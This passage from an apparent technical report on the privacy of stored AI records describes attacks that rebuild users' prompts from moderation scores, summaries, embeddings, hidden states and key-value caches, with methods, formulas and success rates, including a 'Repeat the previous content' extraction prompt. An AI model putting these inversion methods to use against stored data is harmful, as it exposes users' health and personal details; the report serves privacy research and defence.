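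The result depended on the prompts resembling the training set. The exact-match rate fell to about 10% on code prompts and to 6% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, which contain a lot of toxic content. Of the three sets, the Anthropic conversations are probably the most similar to what a safety classifier flags.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, roughly doubled the exact-match rate by using the probabilities from many steps of the answer. They reasoned that an answer may not reflect some details of the prompt until later. Storing 32,000 numbers for each step would take a lot of space, so they looked for a way to compress them.

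Just before it outputs probabilities, a language model holds a list of D numbers, h, called the hidden state. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(w_i · h) / Z

where w_i is a fixed list of weights for that token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value for one reference token r cancels Z:

log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

Each such difference is one linear equation about h, so the probabilities of about D tokens are enough to determine h. For the Llama 2 model they attacked, D is 4,096, about an eighth of the vocabulary. An attacker who doesn't know the weights gets a scrambled version of h, but the scrambling is the same every time, and the inversion model learns to account for it.

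| Hidden prompts given to | Exact match, one step (Morris and colleagues) | Exact match, many steps (Nazir and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, general instructions | 23% | 51% |
| Llama 2 Chat, code | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Anthropic conversations | 7% | 13% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, general instructions | Not tested | 33% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, Anthropic conversations | Not tested | 5% |

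Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 resists better because its later training was more thorough. An earlier method that used several written answers had already reached 17% on code, so the gain on code is smaller than it appears in the table.

### Why a dozen scores reveal much less

These experiments give an upper estimate of what moderation scores could reveal about a prompt. In its best setting, the attack by Nazir and colleagues used about 270,000 numbers per prompt (nearly 4,200 at each of 64 steps), compared with 13 in a moderation record, and still failed to recover about half the prompts exactly.

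Many classifiers put a single linear layer on top of a hidden state, so each score gives one linear equation about that state. Thirteen scores give 13 equations in perhaps thousands of unknowns, which leaves nearly all of the hidden state undetermined. Morris and colleagues tested a milder loss of information by removing parts of the probability list. Reconstruction was poor until they restored almost the whole list.

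Training widens the gap. A language model has to keep track of whether the sister stopped taking lithium or insulin, because the next words depend on it. Developers train a self-harm classifier to give both versions about the same score. As a result, a moderation score leaves out most of the detail an attacker would want.

Counting equations doesn't prove that a prompt can't be recovered from its scores. Like a hash, 13 precise numbers could encode a whole sentence, but an attacker would still have to extract it. *PTP* (2026), which recovers prompts from written answers, counts an inversion as successful if the recovered prompt would have led to much the same output. By that standard, an attack on moderation scores could easily succeed yet reveal almost nothing about the original prompt, because many different prompts have similar scores.

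No study has tested this directly, but it is reasonable to conclude that nobody can rebuild an ordinary prompt from a dozen scores, and that anyone can tell its subject from them. It is still unclear whether someone who guesses a prompt could use the scores to confirm the guess. A researcher could test this cheaply by running a million public prompts through the free endpoint and counting how many share the same 13 scores at two decimal places, at four and at full precision. Until then, rounding the scores is a sensible precaution. Fredrikson and colleagues found that countermeasures of this kind could stop their attacks with negligible loss of usefulness, and a system that blocks at a threshold of 0.8 rarely needs 16 digits of precision.

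### A score for every token

Some classifiers score a text while it is still being written, so the provider can stop a dangerous answer partway through. One version of Qwen3Guard labels every token as it streams. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that estimates, at each token, the probability that the whole text will be harmful. OpenAI's endpoint returns scores only when the answer is complete. The providers' terms describe keeping classifier results, but none mentions keeping a score for each token.

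Even without an attack, a stored series of scores would reveal more than a single score. Its length gives the number of tokens in the text, and changes in the score show where the sensitive part comes. For the prompt about the sister, the score would probably stay low for the first few words, rise at "stopped taking her lithium" and jump at "the bridge".

It would also make guessing much easier, because an attacker could test one token at a time. The score at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens, so the attacker can keep only the opening words that fit the first few scores and continue from there. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a perfect version of this search on a 25-token prompt would take about 800,000 runs of the classifier (32,000 × 25). Testing whole sentences without intermediate scores would take far more runs than any attacker could carry out.

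Whether the search works depends on two quantities. Let h be the entropy of the text in bits per token and b the effective bits in each token's score. The number of plausible texts of n tokens that fit the whole series is about

2^((h − b) × n)

English carries around one bit of information per character, so h is 4 or 5 bits per token. If each score carries only 1 effective bit, a 25-token prompt with h = 4 still has about 2^75 candidates. If each carries 5 bits, the scores should rule out every candidate except the true text. Scores rounded to two decimals would often stay at 0.00 through a harmless passage and carry almost no information. Unrounded scores might well carry more than 5 bits. This calculation has not been tested as an attack, and it assumes that the attacker can run the same classifier.

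The closest experiment used token lengths instead of classifier scores. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) describes how an eavesdropper on an encrypted connection could work out the number of characters in each token of an assistant's answer, because many services sent each token as soon as the model generated it. Another language model could infer likely wordings of the answer from these lengths alone. An answer often reveals the question too, especially if the assistant repeats it. A token's length is a cruder clue than an unrounded score, and the attackers didn't need access to the model that wrote the answer.

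What the series reveals depends on how the provider stores it. During training, the classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* can use the highest probability so far in place of the latest one. A log of that running maximum would change only when the score reached a new high, so it would not show how the score responded to the text in between.

### Written rationales

For the prompt about the sister, a reasoning model's explanation of its flag might read: "The user reports that a sister with bipolar disorder has stopped her medication and may be planning to jump from a bridge. The user is asking for advice and is not at risk." That explanation is longer than the prompt and contains nearly everything in it. It also includes a diagnosis the user never typed, which the model inferred from the word "lithium". A provider that deleted the prompt but kept this rationale would have a more explicit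 record of the family's health than the prompt was.

Better instructions can't fully prevent written rationales from revealing parts of a prompt. Reviewers use a rationale to see why the system flagged the prompt, and explaining that usually means repeating whatever made it look dangerous. A rationale that is more useful for checking the decision therefore has to contain more of the prompt.

### Clio's summaries and their privacy tests

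Researchers have published privacy tests of a related kind of text, the summaries written by Anthropic's Clio. Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, is a system for studying how people use the Claude models without staff reading their conversations. A small model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private information. Clio then groups similar summaries into clusters, drops clusters with too few users or conversations, and has a larger model write a short description of each remaining cluster. A final model removes any description that still appears to contain private information.

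Clio's summaries of single conversations stay close to the originals. In one example from a public dataset, a user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". The summary repeated the phrase and added examples that weren't in the prompt, such as time and money. Another summary kept the name of a user's video game, the type of match and the user's complaint about generic answers. Tamkin and colleagues had people check 200 summaries, and they rated 96% accurate overall and 98% accurate for conversations that safety tools had flagged. This accuracy is good for research, but it also makes a stored summary a reliable record of what the person asked.

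In their privacy test, a model rated text from 5,000 conversations on a five-point scale.

- About 10% of the original conversations contained private information.
- About 1.5% of the summaries did, or roughly 75 conversations.
- None of the cluster descriptions did.

The rating model gave the correct answer on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples. However, the scale measures only how easily a reader could identify someone. Text passes if it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. "The user asks how to talk to a sister who has stopped taking lithium" would pass easily because it names nobody. If this summary is stored next to an account name, passing doesn't make the user anonymous, because the account already identifies them.

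Clio also has a safety mode. Tamkin and colleagues report that safety runs omit the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and that staff can link the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts those results to a small number of authorised staff and excludes some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. The paper doesn't give a retention period for the summaries from these runs. The published privacy results therefore describe the research mode, although the safety mode more closely resembles the records in question.

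An outside test found much more in the summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used a local copy of Clio to summarize 100 invented medical conversations, each with a person's age, gender, symptoms and disease. The table shows how often each fact remained in the summary of the individual conversation, for two of the four model families tested.

| Fact in the conversation | Still in the summary, Claude | Still in the summary, Qwen |
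|---|---|---|
| Age | 22% | 44% |
| Gender | 53% | 63% |
| Symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Disease | 49% | 73% |

The invented conversations contained all four facts by design, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary chats, where most people mention no disease. The Claude version also used Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might do better. Still, about half the summaries included the disease. Some of these summaries don't break Clio's own rules, because a disease without a name attached doesn't identify anyone.

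Annamalai and colleagues then attacked the cluster descriptions, which Clio is meant to make safe to publish. Their attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add their own conversations to the data. With Claude models and 1,000 other conversations, the attack named a disease for 17 of the 100 targets, all correctly. A model guessing from the known facts alone got about a quarter of those 17 right. The attack weakened as the data grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack could name a disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers examined separately and found unreliable.

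Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a privacy group at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from cluster descriptions Anthropic was about to publish. The group identified nobody, and the closest it came was linking one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic had ruled out attackers who plant conversations, arguing that they would not know when a study was sampling or what question it addressed, and that their conversations would have to survive random selection. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, who now help design such studies, would know more than Anthropic assumed.

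For an ordinary user, Anthropic probably has the stronger argument about published clusters. Its studies each drew about 250,000 conversations from a much larger number, and the attack's success rate had already fallen to 2% at 100,000. But that dispute is about people who see only clusters. Someone who holds the summary of a single conversation can read it without planting anything or defeating any clustering, and in the Claude test the summary would have given them the disease about half the time.

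A provider can record why a prompt was flagged without storing a written explanation, as OpenAI does in its safety alerts. HaloGuard 1.0 ties each flag to a policy category, and one version of Qwen3Guard outputs its verdict and category in a fixed format with no room for the user's words. But a reviewer who sees only "self-harm, intent" can't tell whether the user was in danger, worried about a sister or writing a novel.

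## Rebuilding text from embeddings and activations

Embeddings can reveal the text they came from, especially when it is short, though developers have often treated them as a safe substitute for it. People can't read an embedding the way they can read a written rationale, but researchers have recovered the exact original wording from many embeddings of short texts. They have done better still with activations, the larger sets of numbers that a language model computes while it processes a prompt.

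In the most successful attacks, the attacker knows which encoder produced the embedding, can run that encoder on other texts, and has a large collection of texts paired with their embeddings. With an API key, an attacker can run a commercial encoder and build the collection. The encoder is often easy to guess because so many developers use the same few, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They calculated that embedding five million short documents cost $35 at OpenAI's prices that year. For attackers with less access, *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method that needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

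### How vec2text works

Early attacks recovered many of a text's words but not the exact text. In 2020 Song and Raghunathan recovered words from an embedding, but not their order. In 2023 Li, Xu and Song published GEIA, which gives the embedding to a language model as its first token and trains the model to write the original text. Morris and colleagues tried both methods on 32-token passages from Wikipedia. Each recovered about half the tokens but reproduced no passage exactly.

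Their own method, vec2text, treats the problem as a search. If e is the stolen embedding and φ is the encoder, the attacker wants the text x whose embedding is closest to e:

x̂ = argmax cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Nobody can try every possible text, so vec2text starts with a guess and improves it.

1. The inverter makes a first guess. This is a language model of about 235 million parameters, which the attacker has trained on millions of text-embedding pairs. A small added network turns the embedding into 16 vectors that the model can read as if they were tokens.
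2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder to get its embedding.
3. The corrector, a second model, edits the guess. It receives the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two and the words of the guess. The attacker trains it on the inverter's own mistakes, paired with the true texts.
4. The attacker embeds the edited text and repeats the third step. The search ends when the similarity no longer rises or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds, which was at most 50 in the 2023 tests.

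The attacker can also tell when the search has succeeded. A similarity of exactly 1 means the guess is almost certainly the original, since two different texts very rarely have the same embedding.

Morris and colleagues show the method working on a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass.

| Round | Birth date in the guess | Birthplace | Description | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | An artist | 0.85 |
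| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | A German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | A German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | A German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first guess got the name and the type of sentence right but the facts wrong. Every fact was correct by the third round, and the fourth round added only a comma.

Most of the method's accuracy comes from re-embedding the guesses. After 50 rounds, a corrector given the embedding of its latest guess recovered 52% of test passages exactly, compared with 4.2% for one without that feedback. Starting the search from a random string of tokens instead of the inverter's guess made the final result only slightly less accurate.

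### The 92% result and its conditions

The best-known result of the 2023 work is that vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word. The texts were Wikipedia passages like those in the training set, embedded with one open encoder, GTR-base. Reaching 92% also took a computationally heavy beam search, which follows several versions of the text at once and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. With 50 rounds of correction but no beam search, the rate was 40.6%. The inverter's first guess was never exactly right.

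Longer texts were much harder to recover. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, an encoder that developers could use only through its API, the heavy search recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8% of texts of about 81 tokens. The failed attempts at 81 tokens still contained most of the right words, with a token F1 (a score for the overlap between recovered and true tokens) of 84 out of 100.

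The researchers also tested Vec2text on clinical notes from a hospital database, cut to 32 tokens, in which invented names replaced the removed patient names. It recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names, so an exact-match rate can greatly understate what an attacker learns about a person. Specialist terms such as "hypoxic" were harder to recover than common ones such as "arrived". Failed recoveries sometimes also garbled the name, as when "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson".

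### Length and passwords

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the experiments with the attack models the original team had released. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages, compared with the original 92%, and matched the 8% for the longer texts. On datasets unlike the training data, their results were often lower than the original team's. They suspect that the original team used better-trained versions of the models for some tests, and samples of as few as 90 texts.

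They also found that an attack model works best on texts as long as those it trained on. The released model for ada-002, which had trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly. The original team had recovered 60.9% with an unreleased model made for that length. An attacker who wants to recover short chat messages therefore needs to train on short texts, which is easy enough. A low recovery rate in a published test may also reflect a badly matched attack rather than a safe encoder.

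Passwords are a hard test because they have little or no meaning for an encoder to represent. Seputis and colleagues embedded 3,000 real passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost. The attack on ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones (such as "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it was not trained on passwords. The attack on GTR-base recovered none, possibly because it was trained on less data, though the researchers say the reason is unclear.

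Each test embedded a password by itself. A password in the middle of a long prompt would probably be harder to recover, since the embedding also has to represent the surrounding text. But people sometimes paste credentials into prompts with few other words, and recovering such a prompt from its embedding could give someone access to an account as well as the conversation.

### Three current encoders

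In the newest measurements, Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text against GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long so that differences in length would not distort the comparison, as they might have in earlier work. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing.

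| Text category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health result is the most worrying for stored prompts, but the category is narrow. It contains instructions from a public collection that include at least one of 15 words, such as "symptom", "doctor" or "drug". Many probably follow a stock pattern ("What are the symptoms of..."), which a model can complete easily once it has identified the disease. Elaasar and Lopes suggest this might explain the result but didn't test it. The prompt about the sister contains none of the 15 words and is longer and less formulaic, so its chance of exact recovery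 is probably well below 47%.

An exact match is a strict standard, though. In one example for the OpenAI encoder, the original question was "What are the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults?" and the attack returned "What are the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how is it treated?" This counts as a failure, but someone looking for an employee's medical problems would still learn that the employee had asked about type 2 diabetes. Across the prose categories, the recovered texts scored at least 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Code scored between 47 and 68, and the recovered snippets often weren't valid code.

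These figures are lower than the 92% from 2023, but they don't show that encoders have become safer. Both studies tested the same encoder, GTR-base, and its rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 92% to 9%, so the difference must come from the attack and the test texts. The 2026 attack made at most five corrections instead of 50 and used no beam search. Its models were trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, while the test texts probably had fewer than 20. Given what Seputis and colleagues found about length, this mismatch alone could explain much of the drop. A determined attacker would probably achieve higher rates than those in the table.

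Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge several limits to their study. They used one attack method and trained each model once, so they can't tell how well the ranking of the three encoders would hold up in a second run. The choice of test texts matters less, since with 800 per category it would typically shift the 47.4% by no more than 3 or 4 points. They had no comparison attack that works without the embedding, so it's unclear how many of the correct words came from the embedding and how many from the model's training on what people usually ask. They tested only English. They also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details, which would matter most to the person who wrote the prompt.

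The attack is affordable for a company or a university group, though not for most individuals. Training the models against OpenAI's encoder took about 62 hours on five high-end graphics processors. Each embedding then took about four seconds to process. An intruder would need about 48 days to process a million stolen embeddings on one processor, or less with several.

The most exposed embeddings are probably those that developers keep for search. If the counselling app stores an embedding of every message to find similar past conversations, an attacker could partly convert those embeddings back to text even after the app deletes the messages.

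### From one vector to one vector per token

An encoder compresses a whole text into one list of numbers, while the language model that answers a prompt computes a separate list, called a hidden state, for every token at each of its layers (the successive stages of its computation). Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. In Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a 25-token prompt produces 102,400 numbers at each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's encoder would represent the same prompt with 1,536 numbers.

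Providers don't usually need to store activations, but they have reasons to look at them, since hidden states can reveal that a model is making something up or that a user is trying to get around its safeguards. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside safety auditor who has permission to see these states and secretly saves them to rebuild the prompts later. The same risk arises even without a dishonest auditor if a provider logs activations to train or check its own monitors and deletes only the text.

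### Whether two prompts can share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for the usual kind of language model, different prompts lead to different hidden states. A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Their result concerns the state of the last token, r, in a model with weights θ:

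s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

This holds with probability one when developers set the initial weights at random and train the model by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. The result is surprising because many operations inside a model discard information on their own.

The proof has three steps. First, the last state is a real-analytic function of the weights, which is a strict kind of smoothness. For any two prompts, the distance between their states is then either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Second, the researchers construct one setting at which the two states differ, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of making the two states equal. Third, they show that gradient descent can't squeeze a range of weights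 that has volume into a set that has none, so the result still holds after training.

Someone can still build a model that gives two different prompts the same state, for example by assigning two tokens identical vectors. The researchers found no such cases in ordinary models when they compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs. They also found none when they added every possible next token to the ten prompts whose states were closest together.

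The proof assumes numbers with unlimited precision, which computers don't have. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 2^67,000 different prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a state. These collisions hardly protect anyone, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody would send.

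Injectivity alone is a poor measure of privacy, since in practice every prompt has its own SHA-256 hash too. Privacy also depends on how easily an attacker can search for the right prompt.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that makes the search easy. It works because a language model processes text from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.

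For the prompt about the sister, the attacker starts with the first state, which depends only on the first token. They run candidate tokens through the model until one, "My", produces the same state. They then keep "My" fixed and try candidates for the second position until "My sister" produces the second state, and so on to the end. For a 25-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 3.2 million attempts. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses the size and direction of each mismatch to choose the next candidate.

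The same search might work on safety scores if one is stored for every token. But a hidden state has thousands of numbers per token instead of one, so there is little doubt which candidate matches.

In tests on GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens perfectly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Ten of them were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took more than an hour for each. SIPIT also recovered every token in tests of 50 ten-token prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with the models' weights rounded to 4 bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

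For this to work, the attacker needs:

- the states of every token in the prompt, all from one known layer
- a copy of the model, to compute the states of candidate tokens
- states accurate enough that any error is less than half the distance between the two most similar candidates

A provider's own staff could meet all three conditions if the provider kept the states. An outsider who steals activations from a closed model does not meet the second.

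Readers of the paper's title are most likely to miss the first condition. The proof holds even when only the last token's state is available, but the algorithm, SIPIT, needs the states of the other tokens too. Nikolaou and colleagues write that exact recovery from the last state is possible in principle, and leave an efficient method to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) attempts to decode a text from that single state. A provider that kept only the last state of each prompt would hold something about as large as an embedding, so the vec2text results are probably a better guide to the risk than SIPIT's perfect scores.

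Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a method on GPT-2 that checks its choice of token only once per position. With up to 2,000 candidates per token, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and a longer search, it recovered 97.5%. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts on which they compared the two methods, and was 27 to 47 times faster.

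Most of the method's errors were on common short words that follow a space, which have many similar tokens close to them. It recovered content words almost perfectly. An attacker can tell where a recovery failed without seeing the original, because a correct token reproduces the stored state almost exactly, while a wrong one leaves an error that carries over to every later position. By the end of a text, the accumulated error of a failed recovery is about ten billion times that of a correct one.

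### Larger models, longer prompts and missing weights

SIPIT's tests used short prompts. Dong and colleagues attacked larger models and much longer texts with a method that adjusts a whole guessed prompt at once until its states match the stolen ones. The table shows their results for Llama 2, which has 32 layers, on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. Where they tried two versions of the attack on a layer, the table shows the version with more exact matches.

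| Layer | Exact match | Token F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 83 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75 |
| 32 | 4.0% | 56 |

The attack worked less well on deeper layers, but the last layer probably still contains the information. Słowikowski and Majewski used only last-layer states and recovered nearly everything, though from a much smaller model. The drop in the table more likely comes from adjusting all the tokens together, which becomes unstable when the calculation passes back through many layers.

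Length hindered recovery less than it does with embeddings, because each token adds its own hidden state. From the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the attack recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with a token F1 of 87. A text that long could not be recovered from a single embedding. On the 25 longest messages from a mental-health dataset, the best settings gave a token F1 of nearly 98. None of these long recoveries was exact, but they didn't need to be exact to be understood. In one message about a quarrel between separated parents, "ex-boyfriend" came back as "ex-boy boy friend", but the rest was easy to follow.

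Dong and colleagues also considered an attacker who lacks the model's weights but can obtain the states for their own prompts. This attacker can train a second model to translate states into text, much as the vec2text inverter does. The method recovered 61% of short prompts (26 tokens on average) exactly when they were similar to the training data. The rate was 13% for prompts averaging 89 tokens. A translation model trained on general conversations produced nothing meaningful from coding prompts. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives some protection, but much less for short, ordinary questions than for long or unusual ones.

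### Key-value caches

Providers do document storing one kind of per-token data, the key-value cache that lets a model resume from a passage it has already read. For each token at each layer, the model multiplies the hidden state x by fixed matrices to get a key and a value. The value, for instance, is

v = x·W

where W is part of the model's weights. If W is square and invertible, anyone who has the weights can undo the multiplication. In the first layer, x is simply the token's entry in the model's lookup table, so finding x reveals the token.

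In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried this on the older LLaMA 7B and recovered the prompts almost perfectly from the first layer. The calculation usually fails on newer models because most of them use narrower matrices, which lose some of the information. It also fails on deeper layers of any model, where x no longer corresponds to a single token.

Their second attack doesn't have these problems. Like SIPIT, it runs candidate tokens through a copy of the model, compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen ones and picks the token that stands out as the closest match. It starts with the tokens that the model considers most likely. The cache of any one layer is enough. An attacker who first runs some known texts through the model can learn how close a true match should be, which makes the attack more accurate.

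The researchers tested this on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the original wording appears in the same order in the rebuilt text, with 1 for identical texts.

| Stolen cache comes from | Attacker has the weights of | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
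| A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B | The original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 7B, its predecessor | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

An attacker who has the weights of the model that produced the activations can recover almost all of the text from any layer's activations. If a company has trained an open model further on its own data, the public weights still work well on the first layer. The weights of a different model are useless, even if it is from the same family.

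In the simplest attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content" and lets the model answer. The recovered text had an average ROUGE-L of 0.42, so it fell well short of the original wording but still revealed much of what the user wanted. Unlike the matching attack, this one needs the cache for every layer.

Luo and colleagues write that providers almost always process, move and store these caches unencrypted, because encrypting so much data would slow the service down. OpenAI and Google do encrypt the caches they store. This protects against an intruder who copies a disk without the key, but not against the provider or an authority that can give it orders, because the provider has to decrypt the cache each time it reuses it.

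## Embeddings under weaker attackers and added protection

Many attackers would have less to work with than vec2text requires. They might not know which encoder produced the stolen embeddings or what kind of text people put into it. A provider can also make an attack harder by altering embeddings before storing them.

Weaker attacks rarely recover a text exactly, so most studies score them by how much the recovered wording overlaps with the original, using ROUGE-L or BLEU. BLEU measures how many short runs of words the two texts share. Both scores range from 0 to 1, but a ROUGE-L of about 0.1 means almost nothing, because an attack model can score that much when given random numbers.

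### A few leaked pairs

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) describes an attacker who has a few leaked texts and their embeddings, and who works mostly with their own encoder.

1. They train a model to turn their own encoder's embeddings back into text, using 150,000 public texts. This takes about three hours on one graphics processor.
2. They run the leaked texts through their own encoder, so that each text has two embeddings, one from the victim's encoder and one from theirs.
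3. They calculate a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into their own.
4. They multiply each stolen embedding by W and give the result to the model from step 1.

The third step is called alignment, and it needs no training:

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Each row of E_V is the victim encoder's embedding of one leaked text, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's embedding of it. The formula is ordinary least squares, which gives the W that brings E_V·W closest to E_A. If there are fewer pairs than the victim's embedding has numbers, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist, and the attacker uses the Moore–Penrose inverse instead. One matrix is enough because different encoders arrange texts similarly, so rotating and stretching one encoder's layout roughly reproduces another's.

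With 1,000 pairs, the ALGEN attack on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 reached a ROUGE-L of 0.41 on English web text. The decoding model was the main limit, since it scored only 0.54 on the attacker's own embeddings. ALGEN scored about 0.10 with a single pair, barely above the 0.07 for random embeddings, and more than 0.20 with 30 pairs. Vec2text stayed below 0.20 when Chen and colleagues trained it on up to 1,000 pairs.

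The attack recovered some kinds of detail much better than others. On OpenAI embeddings it scored 0.53 out of 1 for product names and 0.34 for organisations, but 0.14 for dates and 0 for times of day.

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) also starts from a small leaked set, but trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, the 2024 attack reached a ROUGE-L of 0.22 on OpenAI embeddings of a question-answering dataset.

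### Queries but no leaked pairs

Leaked pairs help an attacker much less if they come from a different kind of text than the target. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave ALGEN 1,000 pairs from general web text and tested it on search passages and medical papers. ALGEN's ROUGE-L against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was about 0.14 on both.

Their own method needs no pairs in advance, because it learns a new alignment for each stolen embedding. To recover the prompt about the sister, it would work like this:

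1. A small language model proposes hundreds of possible next words.
2. The attacker embeds each candidate text with their own encoder and uses the current W to estimate what the victim's encoder would produce.
3. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's encoder, then recalculates W from the results.
4. The attacker scores each candidate on how natural it reads and how close its estimated embedding is to the stolen one, keeps the ten best and moves on to the next word.

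The new W comes from almost the same formula as ALGEN's:

W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

E holds the attacker's embeddings of the guesses so far, and Ẽ holds the victim encoder's embeddings of the same guesses. The extra term λI, where λ is a small constant, keeps W stable when there are few guesses.

Zero2Text reached a ROUGE-L of 0.26 against text-embedding-3-small on 200 search passages and 200 medical texts, with outputs of up to 32 tokens. In one example with a different encoder, the original passage described BACnet, a protocol for building automation and heating systems. The attack returned "This is a BACnet protocol, used in building automation systems", then added a claim about the protocol's popularity that wasn't in the original.

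Recovering each text took about 2,180 queries, which is a small number for an attacker who wants to read one particular embedding. An attacker recovering more than about 2,300 texts would send enough queries to build vec2text's collection of five million pairs, and would probably do better with that collection.

ZSInvert, a method from 2025, also needs only the stolen embedding and access to its encoder. A language model writes a rough guess, then paraphrases and corrects it to bring the guess's embedding closer to the stolen one. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ZSInvert on search questions and answers of up to 32 tokens, with a little noise added to the embeddings. For two open encoders, the guesses' embeddings had cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.96 to their targets, but the guesses' ROUGE-L scores were only 0.11 and 0.09.

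### Working out which encoder a system uses

Zero2Text and ZSInvert are useless if the attacker queries the wrong encoder. *Embedding Inference Attack*, published in July 2026, gives a way to identify the encoder behind a search system. The attacker sends a query, notes which documents come back and compares them with the documents that each candidate encoder would have returned. The measure is the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either:

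J = |S_v ∩ S_c| / |S_v ∪ S_c|

If J is below 1 for any query, the attacker rules out that candidate encoder. Several encoders may return the same documents for ordinary questions, so the attacker also tries random strings of letters and bare instructions such as "Short answer only". Some queries still distinguish the candidates when a second model reorders the results.

The attack assumes that the documents are public, so the attacker can embed them too, and that the encoder is on a known list. The attacker must also be able to query the search system but doesn't need to see any vectors. Outsiders usually can't search a provider's safety records, so the attack threatens those records less than customers' search databases. An intruder who already has the vectors can use their length to narrow down the encoder, since only some encoders produce vectors of 1,536 numbers.

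### Vectors alone

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to extract information from embeddings without paired data or access to the encoder. Their method, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the embedding space of one the attacker can run. It needs a large set of vectors from each encoder, but the two sets can come from different texts.

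Vec2vec trains a translator F₁ from the unknown space to the known one, and a second translator F₂ in the other direction. Training pushes them to meet several conditions at once:

- A separate network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
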